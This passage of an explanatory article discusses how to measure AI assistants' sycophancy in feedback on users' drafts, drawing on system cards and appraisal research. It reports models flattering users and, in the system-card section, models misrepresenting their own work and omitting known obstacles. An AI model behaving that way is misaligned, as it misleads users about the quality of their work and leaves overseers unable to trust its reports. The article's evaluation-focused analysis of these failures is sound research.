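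A developer could apply this method to conversations where users asked for comments on their drafts. Because the messages are real, they contain fewer clues that the model is being tested. But the method detects large changes better than small ones, because the simulated rates of misaligned behaviour typically differed from the real ones by a factor of about 1.5. The automatic labels may also be too lenient, so experts should score a sample of the drafts and replies.

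The remedy also has to keep working after further training. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic went beyond the original benchmarks when they tested their methods for reducing faults such as deception. They audited the models in longer conversations, tried the methods on a model 4.5 times larger, and checked that its other abilities hadn't suffered. Their best method for deception passed these tests. But Anthropic says they didn't test whether the gains last after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A developer should therefore repeat the four-version test after each later round of training.

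### What developers report about sycophancy

System cards can help a developer choose a model to build on, but their sycophancy results often cover something other than feedback on drafts. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026), Anthropic reports that sycophancy is "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, but that there are slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

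Reporting both sycophancy and discouragement is good practice, because a company that measured sycophancy alone would have seen only an improvement. The extra discouragement may have come from the effort to reduce flattery or from something else in training. A developer can't tell from these overall trends whether Sonnet 5 would score a weak business plan accurately.

*How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, an Anthropic report on real requests that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, also found sycophancy in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. These two subjects were exceptions. Vennemeyer and colleagues similarly found far more excessive praise in moral reasoning than in mathematics, so a low average across all subjects could hide a serious problem with matters of judgement. But neither spirituality nor relationships is close to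 reviewing a draft.

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 has no section on sycophancy, even though the company promised after the GPT-4o episode to add sycophancy tests to its release process. OpenAI may run such tests without publishing them. Some of the published tests involve a user's opinion, such as a patient's suggested diagnosis or a suggested answer to a moral question. But they measure whether another model can tell from the written reasoning that the opinion influenced the answer, not how often this happens.

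On the moral questions, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned the influence of the user's suggestion less often than GPT-5.5, which made the influence harder to detect. On the medical questions, it mentioned the patient's opinion more often. A developer should therefore compare the scores from the different versions instead of relying on the model's reasoning.

Later cards include detailed tests of whether a model is honest about its own work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on coding tasks chosen to elicit false claims from models, such as saying that they had checked something when they hadn't. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

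Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. An assistant that hides problems in its own work might also hide problems in a user's, but these tests don't show whether it does. An assistant could also report its own failures faithfully and still call every user's business plan strong.

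None of these published results compares a model's verdict on a user's own draft with an expert's. Any developer's card, including Google's, is worth checking to see whether the sycophancy test used work that the user claimed to have made and whether it also counted cases where the model underrated strong work. If the test didn't do both, the developer will have to run the four-version test on the model.

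### The case for some leniency

Sonnet 5's results raise the question of whether a little flattery is worse than a little discouragement. Research on employees suggests harsh errors can be more damaging. *Loss Averse Agents and Lenient Supervisors in Performance Appraisal* (Marchegiani, Reggiani and Rizzolli, 2016) tested how people respond when an appraisal might reward the wrong workers.

Participants first did a task for a fixed payment per piece, then said whether they would accept each of three contracts. One always rewarded effort correctly, one sometimes failed to reward people who had made the effort, and one sometimes rewarded people who hadn't. The researchers picked one of the contracts at random, and those who had accepted it could do the task on its terms. Failing to reward deserving workers reduced effort significantly more than rewarding undeserving ones.

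A standard economic model predicts that the two errors will do equal harm, because both reduce the difference that effort makes to expected pay. Marchegiani and colleagues explain their result by loss aversion, which means that losing something hurts more than gaining the same thing pleases. Let *B* be the bonus, *m* the chance that a deserving worker misses it, and *u* the chance that an undeserving worker gets it. If a loss counts *L* times as much as an equal gain, the benefit of making an effort works out as

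B × (1 − m − u) × (1 − (L − 1)(m − u)).

With a bonus of 10, the model gives the following results.

| Appraisal | Benefit of effort without loss aversion (L = 1) | Benefit of effort if losses count double (L = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 10 | 10 |
| Lenient: 40% of undeserving workers get the bonus | 6 | 8.4 |
| Severe: 40% of deserving workers miss the bonus | 6 | 3.6 |

Effort guarantees the bonus under the lenient appraisal, but under the severe one a worker who makes the effort might still miss out on money they were counting on, so effort is less attractive. The researchers note that a wish to avoid regret would produce the same pattern, so the experiment doesn't prove that loss aversion is the cause.

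Marchegiani and colleagues also cite Bol (2011), who found lenient ratings at a large Dutch bank and evidence that leniency may somewhat improve employees' performance. This makes it less likely that the benefit exists only in laboratories. But workplace data can't easily rule out that supervisors were more lenient with people who were already about to improve.

These findings support avoiding harshness more than they support inflating scores. In the model, a correct appraisal motivates people more than a lenient one does. Participants in the experiment also earned money for meeting a standard, whereas an assistant's users mostly want information. A founder whose plan deserves a 3 but gets a 7 receives no bonus, and she may sign a lease because of the inflated score.

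Leniency can even reduce effort when it misinforms people. *Severity vs. Leniency Bias In Performance Appraisal* (Marchegiani, Reggiani and Rizzolli, 2013), an earlier version of the study, gives the example of a teacher who sets an easy practice test. Students may conclude that they can pass the real exam without much work. The experiment didn't test this because participants knew how each contract would treat them, whereas users of a lenient assistant usually don't know that it is lenient.

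How much harm each error does depends on what the user will do next. A student who gets an undeserved 3 for a first essay may give up writing, while an undeserved 7 might only delay an improvement. For the founder, the undeserved 7 is probably much worse. An assistant that adds a point to every score can't serve both of them well.

### Encouragement without a higher score

An assistant can encourage people without changing its verdict. Vennemeyer and colleagues review research showing that praise can increase motivation and persistence, but that people may see it as flattery when their work doesn't deserve it. Studies have also linked greater persistence to praise for how someone worked, and self-worth that depends on success to praise for the person's qualities.

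For the café plan, the assistant could write: "You compared three locations carefully, and the same care would fix the forecast, which leaves out rent and wages. I'd give the plan a 3 out of 10." This praises something the founder did and gives her a next step, but she still learns that the plan isn't ready. "You're a natural entrepreneur, and this is nearly there" would hide the problem, though it might feel more encouraging.

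A developer can test whether encouragement changes the verdict by writing an encouraging and a plain version of the same review and giving them to different readers. If readers of the encouraging version think the plan deserves a higher score, the wording has inflated the verdict. The developer can then give each plan's author one of the two versions and have experts score the revised plans without knowing which version the author received. If the encouraging reviews lead to better revisions, the assistant should use encouraging wording, which it can do without raising any scores.
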